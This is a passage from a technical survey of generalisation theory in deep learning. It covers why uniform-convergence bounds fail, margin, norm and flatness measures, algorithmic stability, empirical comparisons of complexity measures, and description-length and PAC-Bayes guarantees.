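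Noisy labels create a further difficulty. Suppose 10% of the labels in a two-category problem are wrong at random, in both the training data and fresh data. No classifier can then have a risk below 10%, so a classifier that interpolates has a gap of at least 10 points, however large the sample. Sterkenburg and colleagues call bounds on this gap vacuous. That seems too strong, because a bound of 12% would still be quite informative. But unlike classical bounds, such a bound could never shrink to zero as the sample grows.

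### Bounds that grow with more data

After 2016, many theorists turned to penalties that depend on the trained network, for example on the size of its weights. These penalties can differ between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random ones, but Wilson argues that some older bounds also pass the random-label test.

Zhang and colleagues had already found a hint that smaller weights may not mean better generalisation. They fitted MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a linear method that picks the exact fit with the smallest weights. The test error was 1.2% and the norm (the length of the weight vector) was about 220. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform halved the error but raised the norm to 390. This comparison is only suggestive, because the preprocessing also changed the inputs, and a proper bound depends on the size of the inputs as well as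 the norm.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found a more serious problem. They trained five-layer networks, with 1,024 neurons per layer, on MNIST samples of different sizes. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a small batch of examples, with one example per batch. They stopped training when the score for the correct digit exceeded every other score by at least 10 on 99% of the training images.

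As the sample size n grew, the test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43). But the weights also moved further from their starting values, and two published bounds that depend on this distance grew at least as fast as n^0.68, whereas even a crude bound that counts parameters shrinks as n grows. With ten times as much data, the test error therefore falls by a factor of about 2.7, while the two bounds rise by a factor of about 4.8 or more.

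The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so this does not happen in every training run. However, a bound that explains generalisation should explain why more data helps, and these bounds could not, even in a setting where it clearly helped. Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the problem was uniform convergence itself, which all of these bounds use.

### A linear classifier that generalises without a useful bound

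To show that uniform convergence can fail, Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem simple enough to work out by hand. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise coordinates are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance 32/D, and they carry no information about the label.

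The classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates. All weights start at zero, and training adds each input, multiplied by its label, to the weights. The signal weights become 2nu, which points in the right direction. The noise weights become the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

Take 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates. Multiply the classifier's score by the true label, so that a positive result means a correct prediction. The signal always contributes 2nu · 2u = 4. The contribution of the noise depends on the input:

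| Input | Signal | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Fresh example | 4 | about 0, with a standard deviation of 1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

A training example gets the extra 32 because the noise weights contain a copy of its noise vector, whose squared length is about 32. A fresh example has unrelated noise, so the classifier gets only about one in 25,000 wrong. If the sign of the noise in each training example is reversed, the memorised noise subtracts about 32 instead of adding it, and the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong.

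### Why every two-sided bound is nearly vacuous here

Suppose a uniform bound ε holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is at most ¼. Then there is a set of "good" samples, with total probability at least 1 − δ, on which every classifier in the class has an empirical risk within ε of its risk. To make ε as small as possible, we can discard every classifier that training never produces from a good sample.

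Suppose we draw a random sample and flip the sign of all its noise, leaving the signals and labels unchanged. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the reversed sample has the same distribution as the original. Each sample is good with probability at least 1 − δ, so both are good with probability at least 1 − 2δ, which is at least one half. The classifier trained on the original almost always has a tiny risk and misclassifies the whole reversed sample. So all of these conditions must hold together for at least one sample.

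The classifier trained on that sample belongs to the class. Its risk is about 0.00004, but its empirical risk on the reversed sample, which is also good, is 1. The bound ε must be at least as large as the difference between these two risks, so it is at least 0.9999.

We cannot leave out the reversed sample as one of the exceptions that δ allows. The exceptions must be the same for all classifiers, and every sample is the reversed version of some other sample, so we would have to exclude every sample. Describing the weights more carefully does not help either, because the class already contains only classifiers that training produces. Nagarajan and Kolter show that bounds which give a different value for each classifier have the same problem.

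The argument depends on the bound being two-sided. On the reversed sample, the classifier looks much worse than it is, but a user only needs protection against a classifier that looks better than it is. A truly one-sided bound could therefore avoid this failure. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this but note that existing techniques give two-sided bounds. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, usually presented as one-sided, are nearly vacuous in these examples. PAC-Bayes bounds penalise the distance between the learned distribution over models and a prior fixed before seeing the data. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats another of their caveats, that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

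### The same failure in a trained network

Nagarajan and Kolter then looked for this behaviour in a network trained in the usual way. The network had to classify points in 1,000 dimensions by which of two concentric spheres they lay on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. They trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons, using between about 4,000 and 65,000 points. The test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training points.

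The bad data set comes from moving every training point straight across to the other sphere and changing its label to match. The network misclassified every moved point, even when there were about 60,000 of them. Pictures of the decision boundary show that it bulges away from each training point and past the other sphere, so the moved point keeps its old classification, whereas near a fresh point the boundary usually runs between the two spheres. Because the points are spread evenly over both spheres, the moved data set has the same distribution as the original, so the earlier argument applies.

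Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny fluctuations around the training points. These fluctuations cause little error on new data, but they prevent uniform convergence from giving a useful bound. The conjecture is plausible for other networks but harder to test, because the proof needs a way to turn the training set into an equally probable data set that the network misclassifies. The symmetry of the spheres provides one, but ordinary photographs have no obvious equivalent.

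Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, offer a way round the problem. They compare the trained classifier h with a simpler surrogate g, which need not fit the training data as well. The risk of h is then a sum of three parts:

R(h) = R̂(g) + [R(g) − R̂(g)] + [R(h) − R(g)]

If g belongs to a simple enough class, uniform convergence can bound the middle part. In the linear example, we can get g by setting all the noise weights to zero. It makes no errors, and h disagrees with it on only one fresh input in 25,000. Nagarajan and Kolter considered this simplified classifier, but objected that a bound for it would not fully explain why the original generalises. The last part of the sum does connect g to h, but to bound it we must know which weights hold only noise. We know this in the example because somebody designed it, but not for a network trained on photographs.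 *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) continues this line of work, using an exact formula for a network trained by gradient descent to analyse the failure on the two spheres.

### No formula is tight everywhere

Nagarajan and Kolter's result concerns one proof technique. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove a limit that applies however a bound is derived. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true risk for every algorithm and every distribution. When models are overparameterised, no bound that uses only the training set, the learned hypothesis and the hypothesis class can be uniformly tight.

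In the birthday example from the start, suppose an auditor receives the 10,000 draws from the student list and a table of 20,000 entries that fits them perfectly. If somebody copied the table from the college's records, its risk is zero. If an algorithm copied the sample and filled in the other entries by tossing coins, its risk is about 25% or more. Because birthdays are themselves much like coin tosses, the auditor cannot tell from the table and the sample which of these happened. A formula that estimates the risk from only the table and the sample must give the same value in both cases, so it will be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of them.

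The theorem generalises this to classes with a large VC dimension d. With a sample of n ≤ d/2 examples, every formula for estimating the risk can be off by about (d − n)/(4d), which is at least one eighth. A formula that is accurate at least half the time for algorithms that happen to return the true labelling must be inaccurate for roughly half or more of the other combinations of algorithm and distribution that the theorem considers.

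A validation set (data held back from training) would easily settle the auditor's question, but Gastpar and colleagues exclude it because, like any test set, it does not explain the result. They call a setting overparameterised only if no algorithm can learn every distribution in a given collection from the available sample. This is stricter than requiring that a model can fit the data in many ways. They believe the theorem covers many published bounds based on norms or flatness, but acknowledge that others may disagree.

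### What knowing the algorithm adds

Knowing which algorithm produced a model can help us estimate the model's risk. For example, if an algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same model, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the training error is a good estimate of the risk. A bound that also depends on the algorithm can therefore be tight where one that ignores the algorithm cannot.

Gastpar and colleagues show that if an algorithm learns some part of a rich class well, no estimate of its risk can be accurate for every distribution. They illustrate this with parity functions, each of which outputs whether a fixed subset of the input's d bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, and with fewer than d examples, at least two of them fit the sample.

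Suppose an algorithm prefers certain parity functions and returns one of them whenever one fits the sample. If the true function is among them, the algorithm may find it from a small sample. Otherwise, a preferred function may still fit the sample by chance, and the algorithm will return it even though it is wrong half the time. Even someone who knows both the algorithm and the sample may be unable to tell which case holds.

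When an algorithm's preferred functions form a linear subspace and it has fewer than d examples, no estimate of its risk can be within 25 percentage points of the true value with probability above 86% for every parity function. For a similar problem with eleven labels instead of two, no estimate can be within 45 points with probability above 60%. The risk in that problem is either 0 or about 91%, so choosing between the two by coin toss would be right half the time.

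Parity functions are an artificial task, but networks can represent them and some specially designed networks can learn them with SGD, so the trade-off applies to at least some neural networks. How much it matters for photographs or text depends on whether the realistic alternatives for such data are as hard to tell apart as parity functions are.

### Why a particular bound can still be tight

These theorems show that no formula is accurate in every case, but they don't rule out one that is always valid and is accurate in the cases we care about.

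In the college that hands out ID numbers in order of admission, the question was whether a student arrived before a certain date. Exactly 40,000 of the possible tables switch between the two answers at most once as the ID number increases. Before seeing any data, we assign half of the 5% failure probability to these tables and the other half to the rest. The finite-class formula then gives a penalty of 2.7 percentage points for tables with at most one switch. Filling each empty entry with the answer for the nearest ID in the sample produces a table with at most one switch and no training errors, so the bound guarantees a risk of at most 2.7%.

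The same bound is valid for the birthday question but useless there. A correct table of birthdays would switch thousands of times, so its penalty would be about 83% even though its risk is zero. The theorem requires this looseness, which does no harm to someone who only wants to predict admission dates.

Gastpar and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone proposing a bound for overparameterised models state the distributions for which it is tight or make explicit assumptions about the algorithm. They also mention the opposing view, that uniform tightness is unimportant because one can check how tight a bound is for a given trained model. Such a check is enough for someone who wants a certificate, but it leaves open why the bound is tight for that model and not for another.

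### A theory of bounds or a theory of training

In 2026, researchers still disagreed about how much these results rule out. On a pessimistic reading, Zhang and colleagues and then Nagarajan and Kolter ended the attempt to explain deep learning with generalisation bounds. Almost a decade after the first paper, nobody had found a bound that avoided the problems they exposed and explained how practical networks generalise.

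One objection is that learning theorists already had suitable tools in 2016. Structural risk minimisation and PAC-Bayes bounds let the penalty depend on the rule that training returns, so the random-label experiment does not refute them. The experiment did show that such tools were necessary, but it didn't supply a measure that made them work for large networks.

Research on how networks behave as their layers become infinitely wide has since made at least one proponent of the pessimistic reading more hopeful about deep learning theory, though not about uniform convergence. That research has produced a practical method for transferring settings such as the learning rate from a small network to a large one.

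In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a "learning mechanics", modelled on physics, that would predict average quantities such as test performance during and after training instead of bounding the worst case. Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, studies of very wide and deep networks, and empirical laws relating performance to dataset and model size. They also argue that deep learning is unusually easy to study because researchers can record every weight and gradient during training. They admit that current understanding is primitive and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. Sceptics add that most of the theory's successes so far reproduce behaviour experimenters already knew about.

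A prediction of average performance cannot replace a guarantee for someone who needs an upper limit on one model's risk. As an explanation of why networks generalise, though, it need not cover every algorithm and distribution, so the theorems of Gastpar and colleagues do not rule it out. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, and they accept this in exchange for a simple account of the networks people actually use.

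## Measuring the trained network: norms, margins and flatness

Most complexity measures computed from a trained network use either the size of its weights or how much the loss rises when those weights change slightly.

### Margins and layer norms

A network that classifies photographs gives each category a score and predicts the highest-scoring category. Its margin on an example is the score of the correct category minus the highest other score, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. Margins can explain generalisation in cases where the number of parameters cannot. Dziugaite and colleagues discuss a linear classifier that stays equally accurate as the number of input features grows. A generalisation bound based on its VC dimension keeps getting worse, while one based on its margin need not change.

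Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a margin bound for networks with many layers. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network f and every γ > 0 satisfy

R(f) ≤ R̂_γ(f) + Õ( ‖X‖ C ln W / (γn) + sqrt( ln(1/δ) / n ) )

For a ReLU network with L layers, the spectral complexity C is

C = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_L × ( Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

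The term R̂_γ(f) is the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ, including all misclassified ones. A larger γ raises this term but lowers the penalty, and we may choose γ after training. ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the n inputs. If every input has length 1, ‖X‖ equals √n, so the penalty shrinks like 1/√n if C and γ stay fixed. W is the width of the widest layer and appears only inside a logarithm. Õ leaves out constants and further logarithms, so the formula shows what the penalty depends on but not its exact value.

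Here sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can lengthen a vector. The product of these norms limits how far the scores can move when the input moves by one unit. The product appears because the proof replaces the infinitely many possible weight matrices with a finite set of nearby ones, and every later layer can magnify the resulting error. The distance from layer i's weight matrix to a reference matrix, which the analyst fixes in advance and can set to zero, is bᵢ. It is the length of the difference between each neuron's incoming weights in the two matrices, summed over the neurons.

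Doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing any prediction. As *Explaining generalization in deep learning* points out, a bound that ignored this scaling would be invalid, because increasing the weights would make its penalty arbitrarily small. In the formula above, doubling the last layer's weights also doubles C if that layer's reference matrix is zero, so the two effects cancel.

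Bartlett and colleagues tested their measure on AlexNet, trained on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The raw margins were similar in the two cases. After division by the spectral complexity and the size of the inputs, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller, so the measure distinguishes the two cases, which the VC dimension cannot do. The product of spectral norms kept growing during training after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth.

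### A product that grows with depth

The bound can still be very loose. Suppose, for example, that a network takes the brightness of two pixels and classifies which is brighter. Its first layer doubles the first number and halves the second, its second layer does the reverse, and later layers keep alternating. Brightness is never negative, so the ReLUs change nothing, and after any even number of layers the output equals the input.

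Each layer has a spectral norm of 2. With reference matrices of zero, bᵢ is 2 + ½ = 2.5. The table gives the penalty for 10,000 inputs of length 1 and a margin of 0.5. It leaves out the constants, the logarithms and the small term for δ.

| Layers | Product of norms | Spectral complexity C | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 16 | 160 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 64 | 1,176 | 24 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 40,477 | 810 |

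All four networks compute the same function and have the same risk. The product grows because it multiplies the layers' stretches as if each layer stretched the same direction as the previous one, which never happens here. If every layer doubled both numbers instead, the margins would grow as fast as the product and cancel its growth.

The path norm avoids this problem. It multiplies the weights along each route from an input to an output and combines the results over all routes. Only two routes in the example have no zero weights, and the product along each is 1, so the path norm is the same at every depth.

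### Why flat solutions might generalise

Another family of measures is based on how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights, rather than on the size of the weights. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Near a minimum, this sensitivity is described by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Adding random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight raises the loss on average by about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. The worst change of length r raises it by about ½r² times the largest eigenvalue.

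*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) explains that one reason to expect flat solutions to generalise is that fresh data have a slightly different loss surface from the training data. Suppose the best value of a weight is 0.1 higher on fresh data than on the training data. Keeping the old value raises the loss on fresh data by 0.01 if the second derivative is 2, but by 1 if it is 200.

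Flat solutions also take fewer bits to write down. If a weight between −1 and 1 can be off by 0.1 without raising the loss much, ten possible values are enough to record it, which takes about 3.3 bits. If it can be off by only 0.001, we need a thousand values, or about 10 bits. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) traces this argument to work from the 1990s and repeats an old caveat that the description is short only if the minimum is equally flat for each parameter.

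*Flatness and Generalization* (2026) divides most guarantees that use flatness into PAC-Bayes bounds and bounds that rely on which minima training can settle in. A PAC-Bayes bound can apply to a network with random noise added to its weights, and more noise can be added to a flat solution before its training error rises. But a bound that covers every minimum with a trace below some limit becomes vacuous once the limit is high enough.

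### The same function made sharper

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, found that the usual definitions of flatness fail for ReLU networks. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. We can therefore multiply all the weights of one layer by α and divide those of the next by α without changing the function the network computes.

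The smallest example is a network with one hidden neuron, with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v. The network has to output 1 for an input of 1, so its squared loss is (vw − 1)² for positive w. Both w = 1, v = 1 and w = 10, v = 0.1 give zero loss and the same predictions for every input. At any such minimum, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2(v² + w²), which is 4 for the first setting and about 200 for the second. If v rises by 0.1, the loss rises to 0.01 in the first case and to 1 in the second.

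Dinh and colleagues prove that such a rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue as large as we like. The volume of the low-loss region around a minimum is no better as a measure of flatness. In the example, this region is a strip along the curve vw = 1, which narrows as w grows but has infinite area. The volume is also infinite for every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network in which neither layer is entirely zero, so all of them are equally flat by this measure.

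Like halving the weights of a linear classifier, the rescaling changes the measure but not the risk, so sharpness measured this way may correlate with poor generalisation but cannot cause it. The example does not settle whether very flat solutions generalise well, because no rescaling can bring the largest eigenvalue below 4.

In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026) answer that question for inputs on the surface of a sphere. For any labels between −1 and 1, they construct a two-layer ReLU network with no output bias that fits n examples exactly and has a largest eigenvalue of at most 3/n. With 10,000 examples, that bound is 0.0003, even if the labels are random. The network can memorise the data and stay this flat because each neuron can respond to a single example.

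Liang and colleagues also prove that, for data in a mixture of m-dimensional balls, the generalisation gap of every sufficiently flat solution shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)), up to logarithmic factors. This rate does not depend on the number of input coordinates, but it is slow even for m = 2, where halving the bound takes 256 times as much data. Whether flatness guarantees generalisation therefore depends on the geometry of the data.

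### Relative changes and later tests

The standard reply to Dinh and colleagues is to measure sharpness by changing each weight in proportion to its size. Adaptive sharpness, for example, can be defined as the largest rise in the loss when no weight changes by more than a fraction ρ of its value. In the one-neuron example with ρ = 0.1, the worst change raises both weights by 10%, which gives an output of 1.21 and a loss of 0.044 for both settings. Adaptive sharpness also stays the same under any other rescaling of individual weights that leaves the function unchanged. Scaling up all the scores still lowers the measure, so some versions also normalise them.

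Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error. They used Kendall's rank correlation τ, which is the share of all pairs of models that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training data, which should have made the task easier.

The correlation was close to zero or negative among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, whose test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Fifty copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on one task with different random seeds, had errors from 45% to 95% on a related test designed to be difficult, but the correlation there did not exceed 0.04.

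The results were better for small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Among those trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks tended to have lower test errors. Across all the networks, however, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the measure. Sharpness mostly followed the learning rate, so it is useful only where a higher learning rate also improves generalisation.

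A simple linear model shows why one definition of sharpness may not suit all data. In this model, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest of them. Coefficients of (1, 0, 0, 0) give 1 on both measures, while (½, ½, ½, ½) gives 2 on the average-case measure and ½ on the worst-case measure. The first solution is therefore flatter by the average-case measure, and the second by the worst-case measure. Which solution generalises better depends on whether few or many inputs matter in the true relationship.

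Recent work remains divided on flatness. Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, replace the trace of the Hessian with its "soft rank", which roughly counts the directions in which the loss curves appreciably. They show that the soft rank captures the expected generalisation gap in large samples if the network's confidence matches its accuracy and some further conditions hold. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that fitting a tighter decision boundary can make a network sharper even when it generalises perfectly. Testing the claim that flat solutions generalise better therefore requires a definition of flatness and a description of the data.

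### Training for flatness

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, seeks flat solutions directly. Ordinary training lowers L(w), the loss at the current weights, while SAM tries to lower the highest loss within a distance ρ of them. At each step it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them with that gradient. A SAM step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary step.

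SAM typically improves accuracy, and Andriushchenko and colleagues note that it seems to help vision transformers in particular. These gains are weaker evidence that flatness matters than they appear, because SAM changes the whole course of training and may improve the network in ways that have little to do with how flat the final solution is. Conversely, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* warns that minimising a measure may fail to help even if the measure matters, because ordinary training may already keep it low.

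### Algorithmic stability

A different approach examines how much the trained model depends on any single training example. Suppose we train one model on a sample and another on the same sample with one example replaced by a fresh example z. The first model was not trained on z, so its expected loss on z is its expected risk. The second model was trained on z, so its expected loss on z is its expected training loss. The expected difference between the two losses therefore equals the expected generalisation gap. If the algorithm is uniformly stable, meaning that replacing one training example changes the loss on any example by at most β, then the expected gap is also at most β.

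Hardt, Recht and Singer applied this idea to SGD in 2015. They showed that if the loss is convex and smooth and its gradients have length at most 1, then β is at most 2/n times the sum of the learning rates over all steps. With a constant learning rate of 0.01 and one example per step, each pass through the data adds 0.02 to this bound. The bound is informative after one pass but reaches 1 after fifty. Deep networks do not have convex losses, and for non-convex losses the result requires the learning rate to shrink quickly.

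The random-label experiments already rule out uniform stability as an explanation, so a useful stability result for modern training would have to concern the average change in loss on realistic data when one training example is replaced. This average is the generalisation gap in another form, so the result would also have to bound it using something we can calculate from the training procedure, and hold for non-convex losses and many passes through the data. Gastpar and colleagues class stability bounds as algorithm-dependent, so their trade-off between learning well and having a tight bound for every distribution applies here too.

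### Ranking thousands of networks

To compare measures directly, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* varied seven training choices, such as depth, learning rate and batch size, with three options each, producing 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Training stopped when a network's loss reached about 0.01, so that differences in training loss would not indicate which network generalised better. Repeated runs and a second dataset, of house-number images, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

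The table shows how well some of the measures ranked the CIFAR-10 networks by generalisation gap. The last column averages the correlations within groups of networks that differ in only one choice.

| Measure | τ over all networks | Average within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
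| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Worst-case sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

A correlation of 0.48 means that the measure ranked about 74% of pairs correctly, while the spectral-norm bound ranked only about 23% correctly. Much of the bound's failure came from depth, because deeper networks generalised better in this study but the bound usually rose with depth, giving a correlation of −0.91. Higher dropout also reduced the gap while increasing the norms. A bound only has to be above the risk, so a valid guarantee can rank networks in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

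The best measure in the table has the opposite weakness. It ranks networks well, but it is only one part of a bound, so it guarantees nothing about any network's risk. The ranking also doesn't show that the measure affects the gap, since a training choice might change both. The study tried to check for this by holding up to two choices fixed and calculating how much information the measure still gave about the gap. The best measure scored 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the study describes its method as only a small step towards identifying causes.

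### Averages that hide failures

Dziugaite and colleagues objected to averaging a measure's results across different kinds of change, because a theory that explains generalisation should not fail badly whenever the depth changes, even if it does well on most other changes. They compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, trained ten networks for each setting, and recorded how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalisation gap. They discarded pairs whose gaps were too similar to compare reliably.

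Each of the 24 measures made the wrong prediction every time for at least one type of change. Most measures predicted the effect of changing the amount of training data well, although some norm-based bounds rose with more data in small networks, a failure that Nagarajan and Kolter also found. Nearly all the measures had difficulty with changes in depth. Width was hard to study because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a clear difference in the generalisation gap.

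A measure can fail completely in one of thousands of comparisons and still be useful for choosing between models. On the house-number images alone, some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the comparisons. But the results depend heavily on which networks a study includes. On CIFAR-10, no measure predicted the effect of depth much better than a coin toss on average, whereas the earlier study had found several that predicted it well.

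### Small changes in training

Zhang and Louis tested whether measures stay the same under small changes in training that barely affect the test error. They trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training sample grew. With Adam, another common optimiser, at the same learning rate, the norm was near 0.1 and both rose and fell as the sample grew. When they lowered Adam's learning rate to 0.001, the norm again started above 100,000 and fell by a factor of about 10,000.

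The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted all its training data, rising with one optimiser and falling with the other. For networks whose predictions do not depend on the scale of their weights, Zhang and Louis prove that two training schedules can give identical predictions at every step while the weights grow much larger under one of them. Measures based on weight size then rise greatly even though generalisation is unchanged.

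A PAC-Bayes measure based on the distance of the weights from zero was less sensitive to the optimiser, but it gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, even though the test errors were very different. Parameter counts were the most stable measure because small changes in training do not affect them. However, they had ranked networks worse than chance in the earlier comparison.

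On this evidence, nobody should rely on a measure computed from the weights to predict generalisation in a new setting without first testing it there. Some researchers reply that a measure should depend on the optimiser, because the optimiser affects which function a network learns. Zhang and Louis accept this, but object to measures that change by orders of magnitude while the test error barely changes. They recommend measuring the function instead of the weights, for example by the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. In their tests, a bound based on this probability ranked the three image datasets correctly, but it cannot detect any effect of the optimiser because it does not use the trained weights.

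## Guarantees from short descriptions

Rescaling a network's weights can change many measures based on norms or flatness without changing the function the network computes. The description length of a trained model is the number of bits needed to specify it in a code fixed in advance. It avoids this problem because, if several weight settings compute the same function, we can describe whichever takes the fewest bits. A short description also gives a generalisation guarantee, through a small change to the finite-class bound.

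### Unequal shares of the failure probability

The finite-class bound allowed each of M rules to fail with probability δ/M, but the shares need not be equal. Before seeing the data, give each rule h a weight P(h), so that the weights sum to at most 1, and allow h to fail with probability δ × P(h). The total chance of failure is still at most δ. Putting δ × P(h) in place of δ in Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all rules at once,

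R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + sqrt( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

With equal weights of 1/M, the weighted bound is the same as the old one. The 2.7% guarantee for admission dates was also a case of the weighted bound, with a weight of 1/80,000 for each table that switched at most once. The list of rules can be infinite, since infinitely many weights can sum to 1.

P is called a prior, but it need not express anyone's beliefs. Wilson stresses that we may use any prior, even one the training algorithm doesn't use, and that a poor choice only makes the bound loose. But we must choose the prior before seeing the data. Otherwise we could give the trained model a weight of 1 and apply the penalty meant for a single rule fixed in advance.

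### Codes, programs and file sizes

We can get such weights from a code that gives each model its own string of bits, with no string being the beginning of another. If we toss a fair coin for each bit, the sequence begins with a given string of l bits with probability 2^(−l), and it can't begin with two of the models' strings. The numbers 2^(−l) therefore sum to at most 1, so we can use them as the prior. For a model with a description of l(h) bits, ln(1/P(h)) is l(h) × ln 2, so each bit adds about 0.69 to the terms under the square root.

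Computer programs are the most flexible way to encode a model. The Kolmogorov complexity of a model is the length of the shortest program that produces it in a fixed programming language. No algorithm can compute this length for every model, but the size of any compressed file from which a program can rebuild the model gives an upper limit. Wilson's method is to train a model with any optimiser, record its training error, measure the compressed file's size in bits, C, and replace ln(1/P(h)) with C ln 2 + 2 ln C. The 2 ln C term accounts for marking where the file ends. The method treats the architecture as known, which is fair if nobody chose it by looking at the training data.

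The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen published in 1978, selects the model that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and correct its errors on the training labels. For 50,000 images in ten categories, a plain list of the labels takes about 166,000 bits. An 8,000-bit model that gets 10% of the labels wrong needs about 39,000 more bits for corrections, for a total of about 47,000.

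Models that fit random labels rarely have such short descriptions. Fewer than 2^b models have descriptions shorter than b bits, so for almost every random labelling, a model that fits it exactly needs about 166,000 bits, which makes its penalty greater than 1. Unlike the VC dimension, description length can therefore distinguish learning from memorising.

### Eight thousand bits against a held-out test

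Suppose a network has a million weights of 32 bits each, and we have 50,000 training examples and set δ = 0.05. Its description takes 32 million bits, so ln(1/P(h)) is about 22.2 million. Dividing by 2n = 100,000 gives 222, and the penalty is the square root of that, about 15, so the bound is vacuous. If we can compress the network to 8,000 bits, the penalty falls to about 0.24.

A held-out test on 10,000 fresh examples gives a penalty of about 0.012, however large the network is. A guarantee based on 50,000 training examples can match that only if the model's description is at most 17 bits long, which is just enough to pick out one of 131,072 models.

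The complexity bound is supposed to have the advantage of leaving all the data for training. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, say that practitioners typically reserve 10 to 35% of their data for testing. But even a test on a tenth of the data has a smaller penalty than the complexity bound, unless the model's description is shorter than 39 bits. This limit is the same for every sample size because both penalties shrink at the same rate. When data are scarce, training on all of them may produce a better model, but the complexity bound will rarely give a tighter guarantee than a held-out test.

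Unlike a test result, the bound can give a reason for the small gap by connecting it to a property of the model, and it predicts that four times as much data will halve the penalty if the description stays the same length.

### What averaging over models gains

With a continuous prior over real-valued weights, every individual network has a probability of zero, so ln(1/P(h)) is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by covering a distribution Q over models, with each prediction coming from a model drawn at random from Q. David McAllester's version, with a constant that Andreas Maurer later improved, holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every Q at once:

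average R(h) ≤ average R̂(h) + sqrt( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

Both averages are over models drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same models. It is zero if Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on models that had little weight in the prior.

The proof uses the fact that, for any function f of the model, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the log of the average of exp(f) under P. Let f be 2n(R(h) − R̂(h))². Because P does not depend on the sample, the average of exp(f) under P has an expected value of at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ). The bound follows because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares.

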